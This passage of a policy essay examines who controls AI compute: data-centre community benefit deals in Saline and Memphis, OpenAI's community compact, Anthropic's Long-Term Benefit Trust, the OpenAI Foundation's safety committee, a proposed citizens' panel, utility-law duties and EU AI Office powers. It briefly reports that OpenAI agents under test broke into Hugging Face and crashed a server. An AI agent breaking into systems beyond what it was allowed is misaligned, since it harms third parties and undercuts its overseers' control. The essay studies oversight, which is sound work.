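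If the owner sells the site, an ordinary contract still binds the seller but not the buyer. Lawyers have dealt with this problem in environmental settlements. A consent judgment published by Michigan EGLE, the state's environment department, binds the parties' "successors and assigns" and leaves the court in charge of enforcement. Under a decree that the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2026) negotiated, the seller is released from its duties only if the buyer accepts them in writing and joins the case, and the state agrees. Recording an obligation in the land title, where the law allows it, has a similar effect. At a site like Saline, the community would need the tenant's signature as well as the landlord's, because the tenant runs the machines that use the power.

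Memphis, Tennessee, has a local dividend that does not depend on a promise from the company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, opened its Colossus data centre there in a disused factory. Residents had no zoning vote because the building was already zoned for industry, according to ProPublica's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce's Push*. After complaints about pollution from the data centre's gas turbines, the city passed *Ordinance No. 5953*, which sets aside part of the property tax on AI sites for the areas they affect. The city gives the share as 25 per cent, for neighbourhoods within five miles.

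The first allocation, in November 2026, was $3,259,282. Tom's Hardware's *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back* lists $2 million for home repairs, enough for 80 households at the maximum of $25,000 each, and $125,000 for cooling and air-quality equipment. Residents could answer a survey on how to spend the money, but the city decides. The money doesn't depend on a company promise, because xAI, which SpaceX bought in February and now calls SpaceXAI, signed no agreement and pays the same tax as before. But a later council could repeal the ordinance.

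The year's allocation equals about one hour of SpaceXAI's revenue from contracts to rent out capacity at its two Memphis-area sites. Newmoney's *Πώς το κέντρο δεδομένων Colossus έγινε το απόλυτο μάθημα προς αποφυγή*, a Greek report from August, puts those contracts at $2.32 billion a month.

SpaceXAI has offered people near its sites half-price Starlink satellite internet, which saves them $27.50 to $65 a month. About 2,000 people have accepted, and the company has not said when the offer will end. In Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI offers 50% Starlink discount to placate data center neighbors*, Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that residents had asked the company to shut down its unpermitted power plant, not to provide cheaper internet.

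Sharif Virani, chief executive of SPUR Innovation Center near Waterloo, Canada, told Anthony (2026), in *Public-private partnerships keep Canadian AI inference at home*, that SPUR reinvests about 10 per cent of its data-centre profits in local entrepreneurs and gets the first chance to supply their offices and computing. That may do more for a local economy than a one-off grant, but it is an investment that may bring SPUR a return and future tenants. It also provides no money in a year without profit, whereas property tax is due either way. Virani described no role for residents in choosing whom to fund.

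### OpenAI's pledges and the unnamed tenant

Two days after the November elections, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. The company promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, cut its power use at peak times, and give "financial assurances" that protect other customers if it cancels a project. It also promised to publish its plans and noise projections before construction, and to write a "local compact" for each site and report on it every year (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). OpenAI said it had planned the announcement before the election results came in.

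Some of this repeats OpenAI's *Stargate Community* plan (January 2026). The newer part concerns non-disclosure agreements, in which officials agree to keep the details of a developer's project secret. OpenAI said it would stop using them, except to protect security, trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information". That last phrase could cover a good deal, including how many chips a company plans to install.

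The pledge also covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*, 2026). It would not have applied in Milam County or Pike County, where OpenAI rents its capacity from SB Energy, or at Saline, where it is working with Oracle and Related Digital. In Pike County, OpenAI has separately promised an Ohio Community Compact and yearly reports on hiring, water and energy.

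Secrecy weakens a town's bargaining position. Oracle, OpenAI and Related Digital announced the Saline project on 30 October 2025, 15 days after the settlement reached the court. Had residents known that OpenAI was the likely tenant, they might have guessed how much a delay would cost and how far the project's value could grow. MLK50 reported that the Memphis chamber of commerce and the leaders of the publicly owned utility signed a non-disclosure agreement over xAI. Companies have reasons for confidentiality, since landowners raise their prices when they hear who is buying, but this hardly justifies secrecy once the developer has an option on the land.

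Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the compact unless a town turns it into a contract or a legislature turns it into law. OpenAI has asked lawmakers to write the compact's terms on electricity costs and non-disclosure agreements into law, which is a better sign than the pledge itself. New Jersey already requires operators to pay their share of electricity costs.

### The industry's case against local vetoes

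Developers can play competing towns off against each other. Applied Digital looked at Fargo before it chose much smaller Harwood. But competition doesn't always drive terms down. Kokomo, Indiana, published its rules while nearby communities were passing moratoria, and soon had a proposal from Digital Realty for a 476-acre campus. The mayor refused any tax abatement and expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the campus is complete in 2033, according to Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (2026). Kokomo could refuse a tax break partly because so many of its neighbours were refusing data centres.

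Digital Realty belongs to the American Infrastructure Alliance, a coalition of 20 AI companies, investors and unions that launched in September. Its members include OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). The alliance is campaigning in seven states for common standards that would require large users to pay their own electricity costs, meet clear environmental rules and make enforceable commitments on water and community benefits. In return, it wants local governments to give up moratoria, which its spokesman said resolve none of these issues.

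In an Indiana poll that the alliance paid for, support for new data centres rose from 19 to 44 per cent with these standards in place. That is a large increase, but the funding makes the poll less reliable, and 44 per cent would still lose a referendum. The effect on towns depends on whether the state standards would be a minimum that towns could add to or would replace local rules. A minimum would have helped Memphis, where residents had little protection at the start, but a town like Sunbury would lose its power to refuse data centres if the standards replaced local rules.

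Not all arguments against local vetoes come from lobbyists. A few hundred voters can block a project that would serve millions of people elsewhere. Refusals do not reduce the demand for computing, so developers may go where residents are poorer or, as in Memphis, have no zoning vote. Limits on new sites may also benefit some technology companies. According to the National Law Review, such limits raise the value of existing sites, whose owners face less competition and may charge higher rents.

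Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make the strategic case against delay. In their ranking of countries by appeal to data-centre investors, a one-year nationwide delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a research group cited in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026). That is enough to worry investors, but "disrupted" covers short delays as well as cancellations, and some of the projects will have moved to another American town. The strategic argument is therefore stronger against statewide bans than against a local ban like Sunbury's.

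State governments can override a town's decision to refuse or accept a data centre. Michigan's zoning law overrode Saline's refusal. In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. The ban would stop developers from playing Ohio towns off against each other, but it would also take the choice away from towns that want a campus. Federal ownership may exempt a site from local rules entirely, since local zoning generally does not bind the federal government. This could apply in Pike County, where the Department of Energy controls part of the land.

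A better arrangement would probably combine state and local powers. The state would set minimum conditions on electricity, water and disclosure, and publish a deadline for decisions. Towns would keep the right to refuse a data centre until that deadline. Developers could plan for a delay of known length, and towns could not undercut one another by dropping the minimum conditions.

### Consent to a building

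Even a town with a firm veto over a data centre has little say over what its computers do. The conditions at Saline cover noise, water, farmland, money and the order in which customers lose power. The ballot measures limited electricity, water and land. Zoning law regulates the use of land, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is answering homework questions or training a dangerous model.

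A data centre's user can also change after the town has consented. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to develop its own models. The turbines and the tax stayed the same, and the city had no reported part in the decision. A benefits agreement could require the owner to tell the town when the tenant changes and to report serious accidents. Residents have a fair claim to this information, because a new tenant may need more power or run the site differently. They have a much weaker claim to decide which models Anthropic trains there, since those models affect people everywhere.

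## Citizens' panels, trustees and nonprofit boards

To have a say over what a data centre's computers do, the public needs people inside the AI company or closely connected to it. OpenAI has funded experiments in consulting the public directly. A group of trustees elects directors at Anthropic, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. How much any of these people can do for the public depends on who chooses them, what information they may see, which decisions they may block and who can remove them.

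### OpenAI's public-input grants

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits set by law. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten winners, who then ran their own sessions with the public.

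One team, Collective Dialogues, had Americans deliberate about how AI assistants should handle divisive subjects such as vaccines. Every resulting guideline had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But each session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all, and majority voting overrode them. Another team, Inclusive.AI, measured how strongly people felt by giving them voting tokens to spread over many statements.

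The opinions were less settled than those majorities suggest. Many teams found that views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, which the available speech-recognition tools transcribed poorly.

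In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in its models. It did not commit to following any particular result. Participants could not block any decision, so this was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though more careful than the show of hands in New Haven. OpenAI also chose the subject in advance. It asked how models should behave, which bears on what compute may be used for, but it did not ask where to build, who should get the capacity or when to stop.

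*Shared Code*, an essay by the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, proposes giving a "stakeholder council" of experts and ordinary people a permanent place in company governance. The council's membership would rotate. It could hold a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, though that board's members are appointed experts. The essay leaves open whether the council's decisions would bind the company.

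The contract looks like the better choice for anyone who wants control, because it can give the council full authority over one decision. A council with one seat on a board of seven changes the result only when the other six directors split evenly, and COMSAT's public directors could hope for no more than that.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter to illustrate what this can change. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the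 wrong owner for a public forum. The charter of a public benefit corporation is meant to keep directors from being forced to accept such an offer.

Directors who are allowed to consider the public's interests do not have to answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. The company's remedy was a trust whose five trustees own no shares in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of share, Class T, which earns nothing and carries no vote on general matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Class T generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

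Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company and the trust has a part in the choice. In 2023 Anthropic set their terms at one year. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs was the next to be appointed, in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

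The trust's majority has been fragile. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for at least four months the trust could have lost any vote that divided the board along those lines.

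Anthropic listed its shares in November, and accounts of who now chooses its board differ slightly. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust has four of the seven seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust fills three seats alone and can only nominate the seventh director. Appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Both descriptions fit the word "generally" in the prospectus. If the second is right, the trust and the founders each have three secure seats, and the seventh director, who could break a tie, must be acceptable to both.

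The trust's agreement also allows it to be dissolved with the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, NPR reports. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries that founders and employees could unite to dissolve it during a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts in that vote, they could dissolve the trust without the employees.

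Requiring all seven founders to agree protects Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust more than its critics acknowledge, because one dissenting founder could save it. An earlier version was arguably easier to undo. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not disclosed the threshold. But the protection still depends on a founder being willing to object, and the public cannot provide it. According to the same post, the trust's designers gave the right to enforce the agreement to the company and to groups of long-standing shareholders.

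The trustees receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares, loops reports, and could then act through their directors. Those directors could also vote against a lease such as Anthropic's at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but the trust has no known veto over where Anthropic gets its compute. The founders' power over the board will eventually fade. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) says directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. Staggered terms would slow a hostile takeover, but they would also make directors harder to remove, including bad ones.

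### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they accepted a version in which the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

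According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". An official elected in a state of about a million people is therefore the legal representative of a student in Nairobi, who has no such representative at Anthropic.

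The Foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N, which is separate from its ordinary shareholding. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or, in most cases, create other shares that vote on directors.
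- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profit.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights.
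- The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

The approvals do not cover data-centre leases, although OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for 20 years. The Foundation could influence such deals by choosing directors who share its views. It has much more direct influence over model releases, through a committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

Kolter's committee has used that power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed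 its values on the business. The two delayed models are evidence that it can, although OpenAI has not published which models they were or how long they were delayed.

A veto over releases offers less protection against harm that a model causes before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of unreleased systems. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July.

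Whether Kolter's committee knew any of this at the time is not public. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might well cover testing, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to free use of the company's staff and technology where it reasonably needs them, so the committee could presumably request both.

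The larger weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then became the second, which met the attorneys general's requirement about six weeks early. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* puts the Foundation's board at 11, so nine directors sit on both. A majority is six votes, so those nine can form one without Kolter or Christiano.

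They could even vote to give up control, since the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares. The attorney general would probably have 21 days to object. One advantage of overlap is that the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing. But Kolter gets the same information without sitting on both boards, because he may attend every meeting of the company's board and receive its papers. The attorneys general could have asked for more directors with the same rights.

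The Foundation also decides who benefits from a great deal of money. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By the following September, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion, which would be a little under a quarter of the company at its March valuation. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or $1 for every $4,000 of its holdings. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

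OpenAI has not said whether the 5 per cent stake it offered Washington would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the Foundation's. If the stake came entirely from the Foundation's shares, the charity would bear the full cost of the gift, rather than sharing it with OpenAI's other investors.

Making guardians harder to remove also has a drawback. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board to look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 the brand decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, which led to boycotts, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did to Unilever. Some people would call that a success for the design, but an AI company's guardians might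 make a serious mistake, and the public they act for could not remove them either.

### A panel for one decision

Trustees and foundation directors act on the public's behalf without consulting it. A panel of citizens could decide some questions itself, if it had better protection than OpenAI's grant participants had. Organisers usually choose such panels by lot, inviting people at random and then drawing the members from those who accept. The Collective Intelligence Project cites Belgium's permanent citizens' council as a sign that such bodies can be effective and popular.

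A panel could be asked to decide how much of the Milam County campus OpenAI should set aside for hospitals, universities and public bodies that cannot pay the market price. Because OpenAI allocates the capacity there, the duty to respond to the panel would have to bind OpenAI.

1. **Seats.** The panel has 125 members. Thirty-five come from Milam County and the rest of the Texas grid, and 90 from countries where people use OpenAI's models. If the organisers gave seats in proportion to users, big countries would fill the room, so they use the square root of each country's number of users. Take four countries with 100 million, 25 million, 4 million and 1 million users. Proportional seats would be 69, 17, 3 and 1, whereas the square roots (10, 5, 2 and 1) give 50, 25, 10 and 5. With more countries than seats, the organisers could first draw countries by lot, using the same weights.

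2. **The draw.** The organisers write to residents at random, whether or not they use ChatGPT. If one in 20 accepts, 25,000 letters produce 1,250 volunteers, ten for each seat. A second draw picks the panel so that it matches the local population in age, sex, education and attitude to AI. Attitude matters because OpenAI's grant teams found that online recruits leaned optimistic. The panel pays its members and provides interpreters.

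3. **Evidence.** OpenAI pays an independent organiser in advance. OpenAI and its critics each choose a third of the witnesses, and the members choose the rest after hearing them. An auditor inspects the company's records and tells the panel roughly how much capacity goes to training, paying customers and free users.

4. **The question.** Each member names a percentage between 0 and 5. One per cent of the campus, or about 25,000 H100 equivalents, supplies 219 million chip-hours a year. At an illustrative $2 an hour, OpenAI would forgo about $440 million a year for each percentage point. The members see this figure before they vote.

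5. **The vote.** The panel's answer is the middle one, the 63rd when the organisers rank all 125. A member who wants 3 per cent gains nothing by writing 5, because only the number of answers above and below the middle affects the result, and not how far away they are. Conditions on who qualifies need 75 votes. In a simple random draw of 125 people, chance alone can move a result by about nine points, so a bare majority might not reflect the wider public. Members vote after the evidence and again a month later, and only the second vote counts, since opinions can shift from day to day.

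6. **The reply.** OpenAI's board has 60 days to adopt the answer or publish its reasons for refusing. If it does neither, the answer takes effect. Milam County could write this duty into its terms for tax relief and require the signature of OpenAI and of any later tenant.

A larger panel is less likely to leave out a minority group by chance. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a randomly chosen jury of 12 would include none of its members 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). For a panel of 125, the chance is about one in 500,000. Timing matters less than size, because the panel could sit for six months while the campus is still being built.

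| Who speaks for the public | Who chooses them | What they may see | What they may block | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in OpenAI's grant projects | Teams that OpenAI funded | What the teams showed them | Nothing | Nobody needs to, as their sessions end |
| Anthropic's trustees | The other trustees | Advance notice of some actions | Board decisions, if their directors have a majority | Founders and shareholders, by dissolving the trust |
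| The OpenAI Foundation's directors | Presumably the existing directors | Almost everything, since most also direct the company | Releases, changes of mission and sales of the company | Presumably the other directors |
| The Milam County panel | A lottery | An auditor's account of how OpenAI uses the campus | Nothing, unless OpenAI fails to reply | The organiser, for misconduct only |

### Legitimacy without power, and power without training

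Critics of such panels argue that they lend a company legitimacy without taking any power from it, and the last row of the table supports this. OpenAI could publish a refusal every time and still advertise that it had consulted 125 citizens. The duty to give reasons makes refusing somewhat embarrassing, and journalists or regulators could compare the reasons with the auditor's figures, but nobody could penalise a bad explanation. Whoever writes the question also decides what the panel cannot discuss, as OpenAI did when it limited its grants to the behaviour of models.

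The county could fix much of this by changing one word in the sixth step, so that the board must adopt any answer the panel gives between 0 and 5 per cent. The panel would then control a decision worth up to $2.2 billion a year at $2 a chip-hour. OpenAI would surely resist, and the county might get only a range of 0 to 1 per cent in return for its tax relief. Even that range would give ordinary people more control over compute than all ten of OpenAI's grants did.

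Few members of the public would take part, however. If Kenya had ten seats, the student in Nairobi would have perhaps one chance in three million of getting one. Everyone else would have some reason to trust the panel's answer, because its members would be a sample of people like themselves, but they would have no part in reaching it. They also couldn't vote the members out. A new panel every two years could at least correct earlier decisions, and the public seems to want that. In the Collective Dialogues project, 85 per cent of participants on average supported a clause requiring regular updates to any policy they chose.

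I am not convinced that giving untrained members binding power over the set-aside would be worse than giving them none. The argument is that they would have a few weekends to learn what OpenAI's managers do full-time, would not bear the consequences of a mistake, and might be swayed by a skilful witness. But expert knowledge cannot settle how much weight a Kenyan hospital's needs should have against OpenAI's revenue, and the range limits the damage if the members get it wrong. People chosen by lot are also hard to influence in advance. By contrast, Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

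The objection is much stronger for a decision to halt a dangerous model. Members would need secret technical information within hours or days, but even the first round of letters would take weeks. Kolter's committee is better placed to make that decision, provided the company tells it what is happening. A panel could still settle in advance what level of risk the public would accept, and leave the committee or a regulator to judge when a model has exceeded it.

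## Legal duties, inspection and the power to stop

Kolter's committee can halt an OpenAI model only if the company tells it what is happening. A legislature can require the company to disclose this, and can also place duties on the landlord and the suppliers, whoever owns them. Many of the duties that reformers propose for compute come from public utility law, which governs companies that supply things like water and electricity on terms the state sets.

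### Duties borrowed from utilities

American utility law goes back to *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices charged by private grain warehouses in Chicago because the owners had put their property to a use in which the public had an interest. The ruling weakens the argument that a data centre should not be regulated because it is only a warehouse.

Equal access means that the owner must serve every customer who can pay, on the same terms. This would be a drastic change in Milam County, because OpenAI has leased all 1.2 gigawatts. A regulator would have to ban exclusive leases or make OpenAI sublet some of the space. The regulator would also need a rule for choosing among customers, such as a queue or a lottery, because chips are scarce.

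A duty to serve everyone is hard to reconcile with safety. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, would leave ordinary AI capabilities open to all but require people to prove their identity and location before using the most dangerous ones. An equal-access rule for compute could require the same proof for very large orders.

Published prices reveal when a seller favours one customer. SB Energy treats OpenAI's $5.5 billion of warrants as a discount on the rent, and a smaller AI company that saw the discount in a public price list could ask for the same terms. But a handful of large sellers can also use published prices to coordinate their pricing without meeting.

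Separation would bar whoever owns the infrastructure from developing AI, so that it could not deny chips to rival developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build models and rent computing to their competitors. Congress tried something similar in 1906, when it forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced. Three years later the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it only owned shares. SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, is legally separate from OpenAI, but SoftBank has invested heavily in both and OpenAI owns part of SB Energy. To cover such arrangements, a separation rule would have to count shares and warrants as ownership. Google would also lose whatever it saves by designing its chips and models together.

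Portability lets customers leave a provider, and the EU's Data Act already contains rules to help cloud customers switch. In June 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, partly because switching is difficult and expensive (The Brussels Times, *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*). Gatekeepers must make data portable and their services interoperable, or face fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). By October the Commission had drafted a final decision and planned to adopt it in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*).

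Stanger wants chatbot users to have the same right. At present they can't take their conversations to a competitor as they would a phone number. The right would make it easier for the student in Nairobi to leave ChatGPT, but it would influence OpenAI only if many others left too.

Reserved capacity is computing time set aside for public purposes. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows but does not require member states to offer a "reasonable share" of the time on their AI machines, mainly to start-ups and small firms. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) notes that the regulation also created the legal basis for the EU to own computing time at the gigafactories and pass it on to start-ups. The public pays in both cases, but a legislature could instead make every large campus reserve 5 per cent of its capacity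 for public research free of charge. To recover the same costs from the other 95 per cent, an owner would need to raise prices by about 5.3 per cent (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053), so the other customers would pay for the researchers' computing time.

Conditions on subsidies are the easiest to defend in court because the company agrees to them in return for money. Each gigafactory's coordinator, for example, must sign a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. Belfield would let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, which they want more than a subsidy, only if they submit to safety oversight. A subsidy condition binds only those who sign it and may end with the payments, whereas a general law also binds companies that never sought a subsidy.

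### Would companies build less?

The main scholarly case for this approach is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. They argue that a few firms dominate several layers of the industry, including chips and cloud computing, and that governments should use the tools of utility law alongside public provision. European figures support their claim about concentration. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-European companies control over 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022.

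Opponents can make a good argument that a regulator setting prices would always be working from the last generation's costs, because AI chips last about four years while a water main lasts for decades. Their argument that three competitors are not a monopoly is weaker, since nine firms controlled Chicago's grain warehouses and agreed on prices every year. But nobody has shown that the cloud companies agree on prices, and the Commission bases its case on lock-in.

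The strongest objection is that regulated companies would invest less. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to use competition law to make a telephone company give rivals better access to its network. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and the rivals from building. Congress can still require sharing by statute, as it did for telephone networks in 1996, but that could discourage building for the same reason.

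Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a campus that will be worth $16 billion if demand for AI booms and $6 billion if it doesn't, with even odds. The average is $11 billion, so the campus is worth building. If a regulator caps prices so that the campus can never be worth more than $12 billion, the average falls to $9 billion and nobody builds it, because the cap limits the owner's gain without reducing the possible loss.

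Utility regulators have traditionally dealt with this by letting the company recover its reasonable costs whatever happens. A guarantee that raised the bad outcome to $8 billion would bring the average back to the $10 billion needed to break even. Nvidia's reported guarantee in Ohio does something similar for SB Energy. Under public regulation, though, customers or taxpayers would bear the risk and could have to pay for empty data halls.

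The objection is therefore serious for price caps and forced sharing. Amazon said that even gatekeeper status risks discouraging investment, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*. But portability takes away only the profit a company earns from customers who want to leave, and publishing prices costs a company very little. People who want AI development to slow down may not see weaker investment as a drawback.

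Utility duties mostly affect who gets the capacity and who receives the profit. They do little about dangerous uses, because utilities are meant to supply customers without asking much about what they do with the service. Stopping a dangerous training run requires someone who knows about it and has the authority to act.

### From the landlord to the tenant

The companies in a data-centre deal see very different things.

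| Party | Example | What it can see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | SB Energy in Milam County | Electricity and cooling load | The power, though a lease would normally forbid it |
| Chip owner | Unclear in Milam County | Payments and the state of the equipment | The chips' use, by repossessing them after a default |
| Cloud operator | Oracle, at other OpenAI sites | Customer's identity, chip-hours and network traffic | The customer's account |
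| Tenant and developer | OpenAI | The work itself | Anything it runs |

If a regulator asked SB Energy what was running in Milam County, the company could truthfully say it didn't know. A cloud operator could say how many chips were busy, but it usually can't look at the customer's code or data. Each can point to a contract that makes someone else responsible. The AI developer knows the most about what is running and has the strongest reason not to disclose it.

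Cloud operators are the most useful outside source of information on how compute is used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 US executive order that required them to check the identity of foreign customers and report when foreigners used their machines to train large models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a duty would also miss sites where the developer runs its own servers, because no cloud operator would hold the records. OpenAI's position as direct tenant in Milam County suggests it will run the servers there itself.

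A statute could close the gaps by making the tenant answer to the regulator and giving the landlord, chip owner and cloud operator back-up duties. These three would keep records and admit inspectors. If the tenant did not obey an order to stop within, say, 24 hours, the cloud operator would have to suspend the tenant's account. If the operator failed to do so, the landlord would have to cut the power. Each contract would have to include these duties, so they would also apply to a new tenant, such as Microsoft at Abilene.

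The statute would also have to protect landlords who obey a safety order from lawsuits for breaking the lease, and specify who pays for the idle time. At the rate for SB Energy's Austin campus, the rent in Milam County would be about $8 million a day. Lenders would want to know in advance whether a safety order excused the tenant from paying rent, and they would charge for the risk if it did.

### What the European Commission can order

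Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the strongest published powers over AI developers outside China. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out how they work in three steps. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, using independent experts and, if necessary, the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

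The maximum fine for refusing to hand over documents or give access is lower than the one for breaking the main rules, at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €200 million for refusing and €600 million for breaking the main rules. A developer whose documents would prove a serious breach might find it cheaper to withhold them, although the Commission could still pursue the breach by other means.

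The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They do not cover companies that only own data centres, so they apply to Google as the developer of Gemini but not to SB Energy or Related Digital, which develop no models. The powers Christoph lists also do not include a right to enter buildings. If the Commission barred an OpenAI model from the EU, OpenAI could still train its successor in Texas.

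Other EU laws and proposals cover data-centre and cloud companies, but none gives anyone a reason to ask what a particular cluster is training. The NIS2 security directive requires these companies to manage cyber risks, another law covers those that serve banks, and energy rules make data centres more transparent about their efficiency. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims mainly to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

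The European Commission moves cautiously even against developers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and holds its formal powers in reserve. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

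### The 2026 test incidents

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July strained the system. Its agents were taking part in the company's own test, which was not run on a public body's premises or for an outside customer.

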